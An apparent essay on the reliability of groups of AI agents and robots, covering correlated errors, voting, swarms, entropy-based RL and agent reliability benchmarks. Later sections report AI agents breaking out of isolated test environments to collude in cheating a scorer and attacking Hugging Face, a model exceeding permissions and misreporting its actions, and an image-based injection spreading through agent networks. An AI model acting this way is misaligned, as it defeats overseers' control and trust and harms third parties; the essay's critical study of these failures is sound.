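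| What the group needs | Each run right with probability 0.8 | Each run right with probability 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| A single run, for comparison | 80% | 40% |
| A majority of five | 94% | 32% |
| At least one success in five | 99.97% | 92% |
| Five successes in five | 33% | 1% |

A group of drones looking for a lost hiker needs only one drone to succeed, and a programmer with a good test needs only one program that passes it. Other jobs need every member to succeed, so each extra member makes the group less reliable. The same five agents can therefore be much more or much less reliable than one, depending on the job.

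When agents pass work along a chain, the result depends on every agent doing its part correctly. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), the language model GPT-3.5 repeatedly rewrote 100 news articles in different styles, such as a humorous one or one for teenagers. The share of a set of factual questions that the model could answer from the text fell from about 96% at first to below 60% by the eighth rewrite. Losing about 6% of the remaining facts at each step is enough to produce that fall. Newer models probably lose less at each step, but small losses still add up over a long chain.

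### When wrong answers scatter

Voting can help even when agents are usually wrong, as long as their wrong answers differ. Suppose a question asks for a number, each of five agents independently gets it right with probability 0.4, and no two wrong agents give the same number. The right answer wins if at least two agents find it, which happens 66% of the time.

Wang and colleagues (2022) used this effect in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*. They had one model work through each problem many times, with some randomness in its choice of words, and took the most common final answer. Voting raised accuracy by up to 17.9 percentage points on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) attributes this gain to different runs failing at different steps. The method only works if single runs are somewhat unpredictable, because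 a model that gives the same answer every time gains nothing from a second try.

*Beyond Exponential Decay* cites later work in which voting added less as a model's first answers became more accurate. A model that is right 98% of the time can gain at most two percentage points, though that may still matter to a hospital. If five runs of such a model failed independently, a majority vote would cut the failure rate from one in 50 to about one in 13,000. But if one question in 200 misleads every run in the same way, the failure rate cannot fall below one in 200, however many runs vote.

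### How correlation limits a group

Errors are correlated if they tend to occur together. Suppose *n* agents each estimate a quantity, the variance of each estimate is σ², and the correlation between any two estimates is ρ. The variance of their average is

σ²[1 + (*n* − 1)ρ]/*n*

The formula comes from the variance of the estimates' sum. This variance consists of *n* terms of σ², one for each agent, and *n*(*n* − 1) terms of ρσ², one for each ordered pair of agents. Averaging divides the sum by *n*, which divides its variance by *n*².

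| Share of one agent's variance that remains | 5 agents | 10 agents | 100 agents | Unlimited agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ρ = 0 | 20% | 10% | 1% | 0% |
| ρ = 0.3 | 44% | 37% | 31% | 30% |
| ρ = 0.9 | 92% | 91% | 90% | 90% |

Averaging the answers of a hundred independent agents removes 99% of the variance of a single agent's answer. If the agents' errors have a correlation of 0.3, going from 10 agents to 100 lowers the remaining variance only from 37% to about 31%. Averaging also doesn't remove a bias that all the agents share. If every agent overestimates by 10%, so does the average, however many agents there are.

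Votes run into the same limit. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) represents a group of language models by giving each model *j* a hidden score on each question:

*Zⱼ* = √ρ *U* + √(1 − ρ) *ξⱼ*

Here *U* is luck that all the models share, such as how misleading the question is, and *ξⱼ* is luck specific to model *j*. A model answers wrongly if its score falls below a threshold. If the threshold makes each model right 80% of the time and ρ is 0.3, a majority vote among an unlimited number of models would be right about 94% of the time, no better than a vote among five equally accurate independent models.

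### Twenty-seven programs for one missile system

Engineers tried to make errors independent long before language models existed. In N-version programming, separate teams each write a program from the same specification, and a computer runs all the versions and uses the majority answer. People who argued for the method usually assumed that separately written programs would fail independently.

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested that assumption. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program for an imagined anti-missile system. Each program had to check radar data against 15 geometric conditions and decide whether to launch an interceptor. The students were told not to discuss the project with one another, and each program had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment. Knight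 and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million further tests and compared the answers with those of a program they trusted.

Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed on fewer than 1% of the tests. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests. If they had failed independently at the same rates, this would have happened on about 126. On two of the tests, eight programs failed at once.

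Students who had never spoken to each other made the same mistakes. For example, more than one student checked whether three points lie on a straight line by testing whether the angle at one point was zero, forgetting that an angle of 180 degrees also means a straight line. Shared faults of this kind occurred at both universities. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder than others, so people who work separately still make mistakes on the same parts.

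Voting would still have helped. Knight and Leveson's published counts imply that a majority vote among three randomly chosen programs would have been wrong on about 37 tests in a million, on average, while a single program failed on about 700. If the programs had failed independently, the figure for three would have been about one, so an engineer who assumed independence would have underestimated the remaining failures by a factor of more than 30. Knight and Leveson recommended not using the method in systems where failure could endanger lives until more evidence was available.

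In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI coding agents instead of students. They used five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 attempts produced a program that passed the 200 tests. On 429 of a million further tests, two or more of these programs failed together, compared with about 115 expected if the programs had failed independently.

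The programs' failures still overlapped when they were written in different languages or by agents from different companies, and many pairs failed on exactly the same tests. The most common cause was a condition that checks whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, but a smaller circle can hold them if they form a triangle with an angle wider than 90 degrees.

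Voting among three programs cut the average number of failures per million tests from 387 to 131. Ron and colleagues consider this the strongest evidence so far that N-version programming with coding agents is useful. But more than half of the original failures came from one very bad program, which two better programs could outvote. Without that program, the average before voting would have been about 173. The worst groups of three still failed on 419 tests, most likely because two of their members shared the mistake about the circle, which voting could not correct.

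### Different models, similar mistakes

A company might hope to get more variety by using language models from different makers. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, checked this with the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. In a larger collection of 349 models and questions with more options, two models that were both wrong agreed 42% of the time, compared with about 13% by chance.

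Models from the same company made more similar mistakes. So did more accurate models, even when different companies had built them. An engineer who assembles a team from the best models available is therefore choosing the models most likely to fail together. Part of the similarity among accurate models may come from the questions, since a question that good models still get wrong may have an unusually tempting wrong option or a faulty answer key. Tempting wrong answers would still be a problem for the engineer, because real tasks contain them too.

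*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models and found that their majority vote was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best model alone scored 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a client who does not know the law cannot tell which one. On a typical missed question, 87% of the models that answered incorrectly chose the same wrong option.

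Shared mistakes also weaken the common practice of having one model check another. Kim and colleagues found that a model judging others overrated those less accurate than itself, because it accepted a wrong answer whenever it would have given the same one. The telecommunications architect who wanted separate AI systems to write code and to check it would therefore have to confirm that the two systems make different errors, since buying them from different companies does not guarantee this.

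Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which each firm interviewed the quarter of applicants that its model ranked highest. With 20 firms, each using a model picked at random, about 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere. If the firms had instead ranked applicants independently and at random, only 0.3% would have got none. Some of the excluded applicants may have been poorly suited to the job, so not all of the 20% were necessarily mistakes. But when one model misjudges a good applicant, the other firms' models are less likely to correct the mistake than if their rankings were independent.

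### More randomness is not more variety

If different models are too alike, a designer might try to make each one less predictable. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, tested this and several other remedies on Fermi problems, which ask for rough estimates of quantities that nobody can simply look up. They collected about 2.5 million answers to 529 problems from 15 models and averaged the answers in groups of up to 30 runs of the same model.

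Teams of 30 runs of the same model typically cut the error by 1.7%. They would have cut it by 74% to 79% if the model's answers had scattered independently around the true value of each problem. The runs varied independently, but around the same wrong value. For example, if a model's estimates of the water in a lake scatter around ten times the true figure, averaging removes the scatter but leaves the average ten times too high. This shared error made up about 91% of the variance in a typical model's errors across the problems, so 30 runs were worth about as much as 1.1 runs with independent errors.

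Making the models' choice of words more random changed a team's error by about 1% at most, because it spread the answers out without moving their centre. Debate did not help much either. After three rounds in which the agents read one another's answers and revised their own, disagreement within the teams had fallen by 93%, but the shared error was almost unchanged. Agents that revised their answers alone improved at least as much. Anyone who took agreement as a sign of reliability would therefore have trusted the teams more after the debate without good reason.

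Teams of different models did somewhat better. Teams that mixed five models of similar accuracy had 6.6% less error than teams that each used only one model, though no mixture clearly beat the most accurate model. All 15 models were small or medium-sized (at most 72 billion parameters), and larger ones may do better on such problems. But Kim and colleagues found that better models share more errors, which gives little reason to expect larger models to gain more from teamwork.

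Copies of one model may also vary less than people do. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues, 2026) placed 625 agents on a grid, where each repeatedly chose whether to cooperate with its neighbours, and compared them with people who had played the same game. The agents' overall rate of cooperation fell early and then levelled off, much as it had among the people. But the standard deviation between individuals' rates of cooperation was only 7 percentage points for the agents, compared with 17 for the people.

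Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues then replaced a fifth of the agents with ones that chose at random. The group's behaviour fluctuated more like that of the human group, but the agents still responded to their neighbours differently from people. People varied partly because they followed different strategies, which random choice does not reproduce.

### Random bots in a colouring game

Randomness can also help a group by getting it out of a deadlock. Shirado and Christakis (2017) studied this in *Locally noisy autonomous agents improve global human coordination in network experiments*, with about 4,000 people in 230 groups. Each group filled a network of 20 places, and each player had to choose a colour different from their neighbours' colours. Players could see only their neighbours' colours, so nobody could plan for the whole network.

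In some groups, software bots took three of the 20 places. Depending on the version, the bots chose a colour at random 0%, 10% or 30% of the time, and otherwise tried to reduce conflicts with their neighbours. Bots in central positions with 10% randomness shortened the median time to a solution by 55.6%. Jones, Pauls and Fu (2021) note in *Random Choices can Facilitate the Solving of Collective Network Coloring Problems* that a badly chosen level of randomness could make the bots a hindrance. They used simulated agents and only two colours to work out when randomness helps.

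Their smallest example has six players. Ann and Bob are neighbours, and each has two other neighbours. Ann and Bob are both red, and the other four are blue. Ann has one conflict, with Bob, but would have two if she switched to blue. Bob is in the same position, and the other four have no conflicts, so nobody has a reason to switch. The puzzle has a solution, but the group can reach it only if someone makes a choice that looks worse at first.

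If all six players start with random colours and always choose whatever reduces their own conflicts, they get stuck 24% of the time. A group doesn't stay stuck if at least one player sometimes picks a colour at random. If each player has a 15% chance of being that kind of player, matching the share of bots in Shirado and Christakis's groups, the chance of staying stuck falls to 24% × 0.85⁶, or about 9%.

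Random choices worked less well in larger networks. When each agent had about 20 neighbours, they mostly hindered the group, because every bad choice caused many conflicts. In networks of 500 agents with about two neighbours each, no constant level of randomness worked well, because some agent was always disrupting a good arrangement.

Jones and colleagues had much more success with agents that chose a colour at random only when they had a conflict they could not resolve and none of their neighbours had just changed colour. When nearly all the agents followed this rule, they almost always solved the puzzle, whatever the size of the network. An observer who knew the rule could tell when an agent might choose at random, but not which colour it would pick. Jones and colleagues conclude that the kind of rule matters at least as much as the amount of randomness.

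These results are the clearest experimental support for the view that less predictable parts can make a more reliable whole, but they depend on conditions that a drone swarm may not meet. A bad colour does little harm and the player can change it on the next move, while a drone cannot take back a shot at the wrong target. Jones and colleagues also counted a puzzle as solved as soon as the last conflict disappeared, whereas a swarm has to stay coordinated for the rest of its mission.

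Software can also make a human group worse. In *Human-Agent Coordination in a Group Formation Game*, Takko, Monsivais and colleagues (2021) had 30 people swap places on a network to bring members of the same team together. All-human groups got the maximum score in every game, and groups that were half software did worse. The agents imitated players from an earlier game in which everyone tried to unite whole teams, but the new game also gave points for partly united teams, and the agents kept breaking these up. The size of the effect is uncertain because there were only 13 games and the all-human ones were always played first. Still, the explanation that the agents were pursuing the earlier game's goal is plausible, and it doesn't depend on how predictable they were.

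### A faulty robot can anchor a swarm

In *On Fault Tolerance and Scalability of Swarm Robotic Systems*, Bjerknes and Winfield (2013) challenged the common assumption that a swarm is reliable because it can lose a few members and carry on. They studied robots that travel together towards a beacon by staying close to one another, and deliberately made some of them fail.

A robot that stops working altogether does limited harm, because the others treat it as an obstacle and go around it. A robot whose motors fail while its signals keep working is more dangerous, because the others still treat it as a member of the group and stay near it. This can hold the whole swarm in place.

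A larger swarm has more robots that might fail in this way. Suppose each robot has a 1% chance of becoming an anchor during a mission, and one anchor is enough to stop the whole swarm. A swarm of ten robots then gets stuck about 10% of the time, and a swarm of 100 about 63% of the time. These figures are too pessimistic if real swarms can pull away from a single anchor. But Bjerknes and Winfield also found that, with the worst kind of partial failure, reliability fell quickly as the swarm grew.

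So in the swarm that Trusilo describes, a damaged drone that keeps transmitting may do more harm than one lost to enemy fire. Designers could have the drones monitor one another and ignore any that stops behaving normally, but that is easier if healthy drones are predictable. When every drone improvises, it is harder to tell whether one that hangs back has a broken motor or is trying a new approach.

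### Groups that surprise the people who tested their members

Hammond and colleagues describe several ways a group of agents can fail even when each member has passed its own tests. In one experiment they recount, a single doctored image could spread harmful instructions through a network of up to a million agents, because each affected agent passed the image on in its ordinary exchanges. The number of steps this took grew only with the logarithm of the number of agents. If the number of affected agents doubled at each step, 20 steps would reach a million.

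In another experiment they report, agents played a repeated game that rewards cooperation but tempts each player to cheat. Successful strategies passed to the next generation of agents. Groups built on Anthropic's Claude kept cooperating about 80% to 90% of the time. Groups built on OpenAI's GPT-4 began at around 70% and declined, while those built on Google's Gemini often fell below 60%. The models had similar capabilities at the start, so testing them individually for skill would not have shown which groups would keep cooperating. Several newer versions of all three models have since been released, and they may behave differently.

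Hammond and colleagues warn that most developers still test AI systems in isolation, and that many agents will run on a few similar models. They suggest using more varied models, watching for correlated behaviour and introducing updates gradually. Using varied models will probably help less than they hope, because models from different companies often make the same mistakes. Monitoring the agents together is more promising, because it does not require guessing in advance how similar they are.

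### Isolated agents that worked together

In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents were taking a cybersecurity test, each in a separate environment. They found a way to exchange messages without permission and used it to help one another cheat. About 700 of them then joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) investigated the incident for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. The figures come from Greenblatt's summary of the report for Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

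Any forecast that treats the members of such a group as independent can be wrong. If the operators had estimated that one agent in 100 would misbehave, they would have expected about 12 cases among 1,200 independent agents, and almost never more than 25. But once agents can communicate, one agent's discovery is available to all of them. More than 50 agents were posting messages within a few hours of the first one.

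Working together probably made the agents better at what they were trying to do. The most common reason they gave for joining the attack was to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it. NIST defines reliability by whether a system does what is required of it, and nobody had required the agents to cheat or to break into another company. By that definition, working together made the group less reliable.

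Wijk and colleagues spent only six days in total at OpenAI, and almost all their data came from the week of 7 to 13 July. Their agreement with the company covered how the agents behaved, reasoned and collaborated, but not how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how far the intrusion went. The report is therefore strong evidence that supposedly isolated agents can coordinate, but weak evidence of how often they do.

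It also provides little evidence about varied groups. An internal OpenAI model carried out most of the attack, and GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model involved, accounted for about 5% of the activity. Agents built on the same model may find the same plan persuasive, just as copies of a model tend to make the same mistakes. A group built on several models might have coordinated less, but nobody has tested this.

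## Do inventive agents cope better when conditions change?

A single agent can have variety too, if it knows more than one way to do its job. Suppose roadworks independently close each of three routes to a hospital on 20% of days. A delivery robot that knows only one route fails on 20% of days. A robot that knows all three, and can turn back and try another, fails only when roadworks close all three, which happens on 0.8% of days.

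A robot can gain this advantage and still be predictable. It can try the routes in the same order every day, so that hospital staff always know where to look for it. People who call an agent inventive may mean that it knows several methods, that it chooses among them at random, or that it invents new ones as it goes, and the evidence for each differs.

### A robot that lost a leg

In *Robots that can adapt like animals* (2014), Cully, Clune and colleagues gave a six-legged robot about 13,000 ways of walking. The robot had 18 motors, and 36 numbers determined each gait. Before the robot went into use, a program tried millions of gaits in a simulator. It sorted them by the proportion of time each leg spent on the ground and kept the fastest gait for each combination of these proportions. The resulting map gave an expected speed for every gait it contained.

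If the robot slows down after an injury, it uses the map as follows:

1. It picks a gait that the map rates highly or that it knows little about.
2. It walks that way for a few seconds and measures its speed.
3. It corrects the expected speed of that gait and of similar ones. If a gait that leans heavily on one leg fails, the robot expects less of other gaits that lean on that leg.
4. It stops once it has found a gait with more than 90% of the best speed that it still expects from any gait.

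The robot found gaits without identifying what was broken. Cully and colleagues compared these gaits with a standard hand-designed one.

| Condition | Standard gait (metres per second) | Gait the robot found (median) |
|---|---|---|
| No damage | 0.24 | 0.32 |
| One leg shortened by half | 0.04 | 0.24 |
| One leg without power | 0.03 | 0.22 |
| One leg missing | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| Two legs missing | 0.05 | 0.17 |
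| Makeshift repair to one leg | 0.12 | 0.30 |

The robot typically needed about a minute and eight trials to adapt when one leg was shortened, unpowered or missing, or when two legs were missing. The same method helped a robotic arm cope with 14 kinds of joint damage.

The standard gait was easy to beat because nobody had designed it for a damaged robot. Engineers who expected a missing leg could have prepared a gait for it. But Cully and colleagues point out that engineers cannot foresee every kind of damage to a complex robot, and with the map they don't need to.

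This is good evidence that knowing many methods helps a robot adapt, but not that improvising does. When the researchers removed the map and let a standard search method look for new gaits directly, it found none that worked. An engineer can also review the 13,000 gaits beforehand and delete any that look dangerous. She can't predict which one the robot will use after an accident, but a healthy robot keeps its usual gait and uses the others only if it is damaged.

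With this method, the robot has to stumble several times before it finds a good gait, and a drone with a broken rotor may not get a second trial. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Single-Shot Diagnosis and Adaptation in Damaged Robots* (2019), which describes later methods built on such maps, adds that gaits from an intact robot carry over to a damaged one mainly in complex machines, such as robots with many legs. A two-wheeled cart that loses a wheel has few other ways to move.

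### Rewarding an agent for randomness

An agent that has no time to notice a problem and try something else could vary its behaviour in advance. Eysenbach and Levine (2021), in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, worked out when this helps. RL stands for reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives rewards and gradually learns a policy for choosing actions that earn more. If the program can observe everything relevant, some policy without any randomness always does as well as the best random one. Maximum entropy RL changes this by paying the program for randomness as well. It maximises

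*J* = E[Σ (*r*(*sₜ*, *aₜ*) + α*H*(*aₜ* | *sₜ*))]

Here *r* is the reward for taking action *a* in situation *s* at step *t*, Σ sums over the steps, and E is the average over many attempts. *H* is the entropy of the program's choice, which is zero if it always takes the same action in that situation and highest if it takes all actions equally often. α sets how much weight randomness gets relative to reward.

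For example, a program might make a single choice, earning 2 for going left and 1 for going right. Without the entropy bonus, it always goes left. If α is 1, the best policy is to go left 73% of the time. The average reward falls to 1.73, but the bonus of 0.58 raises the total to 2.31. If α is 0.1, the bonus is small and the program remains almost entirely predictable, going left more than 99.99% of the time.

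Eysenbach and Levine trained simulated robots with and without the bonus and then changed the task. In one test, the robots had learned to push a puck to a goal, and the researchers put an obstacle in the way. The robot trained without the bonus always took the same route and almost always hit the obstacle, while the one trained with it used many routes and often got round the obstacle. In another test, the robots had to put a peg into a hole, and a program moved the hole to wherever it would cause the most trouble. Both robots coped with small shifts. At 1.5 or 2 centimetres, only the robot trained with the bonus succeeded, and beyond that neither did.

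### What the guarantee covers

Eysenbach and Levine also proved a lower limit on how badly such a policy, π, can do when an opponent changes its surroundings:

min *J*(π; *p̃*, *r*) ≥ exp(*J*(π; *p*, *r̄*) + log *T*)

The letter *p* stands for the dynamics of the training environment, meaning how likely each new situation is after each action. On the left, the opponent replaces *p* with the most harmful dynamics *p̃* that the rules allow. On the right is a quantity that engineers can calculate from the training environment, where each attempt lasts *T* steps. To get the guarantee for the reward *r* that they care about, they have to train the program on a more pessimistic one:

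*r̄* = (1/*T*) log *r*(*sₜ*, *aₜ*) + *H*(*sₜ₊₁* | *sₜ*, *aₜ*)

The logarithm makes a drop from 2 to 1 as bad as a drop from 100 to 50, which discourages gambling. The entropy term encourages the program to stay where the environment itself is random, because an opponent finds it harder to exploit the program there. If a program earned the same reward *r* at every step and nothing was random, the right-hand side would equal *T* × *r*, its total reward in training.

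The opponent can change the dynamics only up to a total limit, through a few large changes or many small ones. If the program chooses from a finite list of actions, the limit in the guarantee is at least *T* times the average entropy of its choices. A more random policy is therefore protected against larger changes, although the randomness also reduces its reward somewhat when nothing changes.

The proof requires every reward to be positive and the randomness of the environment to be finite. Engineers also need to know how random the environment is in each situation, unless it is equally random everywhere, and Eysenbach and Levine admit that this is hard to estimate. They use an unusual measure of change and leave open whether the guarantee extends to the kinds of disturbance engineers normally specify. The guarantee covers only policies with a fairly large entropy bonus. When the researchers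 moved the puck mid-attempt, only the robot trained with the largest entropy weight (α) coped with big displacements.

Where the randomness is applied also matters. In a navigation task, the program had to pass zones that carried a penalty soon after the start. It kept to a nearly fixed path there and varied its route only later, in open space, which often took it round a new obstacle. An ordinary policy with the same amount of noise added everywhere could also get round the obstacle, but the noise sent it into the penalty zones. An army could likewise let its drones vary their routes over open sea but hold them to a fixed corridor near a town.

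### Robustness from predictable behaviour

In the same year, Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine (2021), in *Robust Predictable Control*, made programs more robust by training them to behave more predictably. A car's camera delivers millions of bits of information, but the car needs only a few of them to stay in its lane. A program that relies on many details can fail when one of them changes. Their method therefore charges the program for the information it uses:

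*r̃* = *r* + λ[log *m*(*zₜ₊₁* | *zₜ*, *aₜ*) − log φ(*zₜ₊₁* | *sₜ₊₁*)]

Here *z* is the program's own short summary of the situation. φ is the probability of that summary once the program has looked at the new situation, and *m* is the probability it would have given that summary without looking. λ is the penalty for each bit. A program that could have predicted what it sees has no penalty, so it can reduce its penalty by predicting better or by avoiding situations that are hard to predict.

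In a simulated driving task, programs that were heavily penalised for using information overtook fewer cars. When they couldn't overtake, they stayed further behind the car in front, because following closely required more information. The method only rewards programs for behaviour they can predict themselves, but other drivers would probably find such cars easier to predict too.

These programs coped better than ones that used more information from each observation when observations went missing, when an adversary altered what they observed, and when the researchers made a simulated body heavier or the ground more slippery. In one test, an adversary tampered with the dynamics of a simulated walking "ant". Ants that used three or more bits per observation flipped over, while those that used fewer stayed upright. However, the programs that used less information earned a lower reward in the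 conditions they had trained for, which Eysenbach and colleagues think is probably unavoidable.

They also prove that a program which uses *C* bits per attempt loses at most *R*max × √(*C*/2) if it has to work without observations, where *R*max is the highest possible reward. For *C* = 0.02, the loss is at most 10% of that maximum. Once *C* reaches 2, the limit is 100%, so the proof no longer guarantees anything. A program that uses 0.3 bits per observation passes that point after seven observations, so the experiments are better evidence than the proof for longer tasks.

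The two results are compatible, even though one method rewards randomness and the other rewards predictability. Eysenbach and colleagues show that maximum entropy RL is a special case of penalizing a program for using information. A program that chooses at random uses little information about its surroundings, because its choices hardly depend on what it observes. Both methods discourage plans that work only if the program takes exactly the right action at the right moment.

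On a path near a cliff, a hiker who often stumbles and a hiker who can look up only once a minute will both keep well away from the edge. That margin for error keeps them both safe, even though the first wanders about and the second walks in a straight line.

Unpredictable behaviour can therefore be a by-product of robustness rather than its cause. Unpredictability itself helps when the usual route is blocked and the agent cannot notice in time, because an agent that uses many routes will sometimes be on an open one. When sensors fail, a simple and predictable plan may work better. Both papers report tests on fairly small simulated tasks, so their results are not enough to decide which kind of drone an army should buy.

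### Fifteen models under test

Language models are far more flexible than a walking robot. For example, an agent built on one can look for another website when the first does not load. Rabanser and colleagues tested how well such agents cope with changed conditions as part of a wider study of reliability. They used twelve metrics to measure four dimensions of reliability, which they borrowed from fields such as aviation and nuclear power.

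| Dimension | Question | Metrics |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Does the agent behave the same way when it repeats a task? | Outcomes; types of action; order of actions; use of time, money and other resources |
| Robustness | Does it keep working when conditions change? | Performance with faulty tools, changed data formats and reworded instructions |
| Predictability | Does its confidence show when it will fail? | Match between confidence and success rate; ability to rate successes above failures; Brier score |
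| Safety | How much harm do its failures cause? | Share of tasks without broken rules; severity of the violations |

The overall score averages consistency, robustness and predictability. Rabanser and colleagues leave out safety because an average would hide a rare disaster. How closely an agent repeats its actions makes up a third of the consistency score, and so a ninth of the overall score. An agent that always succeeded but took a different path each time would lose points, although it would be fully reliable by NIST's definition.

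OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released the 15 models between early 2024 and mid-2026. Rabanser and colleagues tested them on tasks from two benchmarks. They used 165 tasks from GAIA, which tests general assistants on work such as finding facts on the web and handling files. In τ-bench, agents handle requests from simulated airline customers. The researchers used 26 of its 50 airline tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in the others.

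Each agent attempted each task five times under the same conditions. The researchers then reworded each task in five ways, changed the formats and names in the agents' tools, and introduced faults, such as failed authentication, with 20% probability. Agents rated their confidence after each task, and a language model judged whether the agents had broken any rules.

Over 24 months of releases, overall reliability improved only slightly, while accuracy rose much more. Reliability gains were moderate on τ-bench and barely visible on GAIA. The components of the reliability score also improved unevenly. Newer models broke fewer rules, and their confidence matched their success rates better, but they were not much more consistent. On GAIA, they were no better at identifying their wrong answers.

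Five runs give only a rough measure of consistency. An agent with a 50% chance of success on every task should score 0 for consistent outcomes, but with five runs it would score about 0.2 on average, because some tasks will get mostly successes or mostly failures by chance. This error matters more when judging how consistent a single model is than when comparing models.

### Larger models and rewording

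Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, while robustness generally improved with size. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more between runs because they know more ways to solve a task. If so, the knowledge that helps an agent get round an obstacle may also make its actions harder to predict. This pattern fits the view that inventive agents cope better with change, but larger models differ from smaller ones in many other ways. A test of this explanation would have to vary the number of methods an agent knows while keeping its other abilities the same.

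Most models scored close to the maximum for handling technical faults. The score is the share of its normal accuracy that an agent keeps when faults occur, so an agent that drops from 40% to 38% gets the same 0.95 as one that drops from 80% to 76%. Because nearly all the models scored highly, the test can't show whether agents with more varied methods handle faults better.

Rewording requests caused more trouble. Models differed widely in how much accuracy they lost when a request was reworded, and the newest ones had improved only modestly. A person would hardly notice the difference between "cancel my subscription" and "end my plan". If an agent misunderstands what the customer wants, knowing several ways to cancel a subscription does not help it.

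Rabanser and colleagues accept that people may want an agent to vary its actions. A brainstorming tool that produced the same ideas every time would be useless, and an agent that explores different paths may adapt better to unexpected obstacles than one that follows a rigid plan. So they let users leave the metrics for repeated actions out of the score. This concession is sensible, but they support it only with argument, since their experiments did not measure whether exploring helped.

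The settings Rabanser and colleagues used may also have hidden some of the effect. They turned off random sampling by setting "temperature", which controls how randomly a model chooses words, to zero. This wasn't possible for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, so those ran at their default settings. Some agents are most accurate at a higher temperature, and people who use them that way may get less consistent results than the study reports. A test at zero also can't show whether extra randomness would help an agent find a way round an obstacle.

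### Erratic and systematic errors

Inconsistent results are easier to put up with if a second attempt usually succeeds. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether AI models tend to make the same mistake each time or different ones. They divide a model's error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the part of a model's error that stays the same however often the model tries, and variance is the part that changes from one attempt to the next. The share of the error that comes from variance has been called "error-incoherence". It is 0 if the model always fails in the same way and 1 if its errors are entirely erratic.

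An agent that always solves eight tasks out of ten and always fails the other two has an error-incoherence of 0. If an agent has an 80% chance of solving each task, and success counts as 1 and failure as 0, its average squared error is 0.2, of which 0.2² = 0.04 is bias and 0.16 is variance. Its error-incoherence is the share due to variance, 0.16 / 0.2 = 0.8. If the agent improves to 90% on each task, its error-incoherence rises to 0.9 even though it fails half as often. A higher error-incoherence therefore does not mean that an agent has become less dependable.

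Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, two small OpenAI reasoning models and the Qwen3 family on science and general-knowledge questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. They usually collected at least 30 answers to each question. The longer the models reasoned and the more actions they took, the more erratic their errors were. This was partly because harder questions take longer. But even on the same question, longer attempts were more erratic than shorter ones, though about equally accurate.

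Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors than smaller ones. On easy questions, their errors were also more systematic. On the hardest questions, their errors were at least as erratic as the smaller models' errors, although that trend was noisy. Making a model larger may therefore not be enough to make its failures consistent. The largest model tested had 32 billion parameters, and current models may behave differently.

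Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI systems are more likely to cause something like industrial accidents than to pursue a wrong goal consistently. Erratic errors have one advantage for operators, who can remove them by repeating the task and taking the most common answer. But voting afterwards can't undo a payment to the wrong account, and the agent's earlier attempts will have given little warning of the mistake.

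The measurements don't fully support the conclusion. An agent can pursue the same wrong aim on every attempt but use different methods, and if only some of them work, its results will look erratic. Hundreds of OpenAI agents joined the same unauthorised attack in July 2026, which looks more like a shared aim than random error. The share of systematic error also depends on the task. When small models estimated quantities in Fermi problems, most of their error was systematic.

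### Success by exceeding permission

An inventive agent may also get round an obstacle that somebody put there on purpose. OpenAI said on 28 September 2026 that it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that the company did so because the model did not meet its standards for safety and alignment in internal tests.

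GPT-6.1 Astra was better than its predecessor at finishing difficult tasks and showed less of what OpenAI calls "model laziness", the habit of stopping too early. But Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests* reports that the model could carry on without asking the user for permission, and sometimes used outside tools when this could be unsafe. The model also gave less reliable accounts of what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was difficult to keep an agent within its permitted scope and still let it push through obstacles.

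Outsiders cannot judge how serious the problem was. The published accounts go back to a Wall Street Journal report, which Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* notes did not name the two safety evaluations on which the model did worse. The UK's AI Security Institute independently tested the earlier GPT-6 Astra in simulations without OpenAI's standard safeguards. According to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*, that model sometimes concluded that an action was out of scope and did it anyway, for example because nobody had explicitly forbidden it.

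Whether such success counts as reliability depends on what people require of the agent. Suppose an older agent completes 70 of 100 tasks within its permissions and gives up on the other 30. A newer one completes 90, but 25 of them by using accounts or tools it had no permission to use. The newer agent leads by 90 to 70 if every completed task counts. If agents must also stay within their permissions, the older one leads by 70 to 65. NIST's definition supports the stricter count, because an agent that breaks a rule it was supposed to follow has not performed "as required".

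Agents need some freedom because nobody can list every permission in advance. A customer who hires a plumber does not tell him which cupboards he may open, and would be annoyed if he rang before opening each one. An agent that stops at every small doubt would be useless for work that people want to leave unattended. But this does not justify ignoring a limit the agent recognises, or going ahead in a doubtful case when it could simply have asked.

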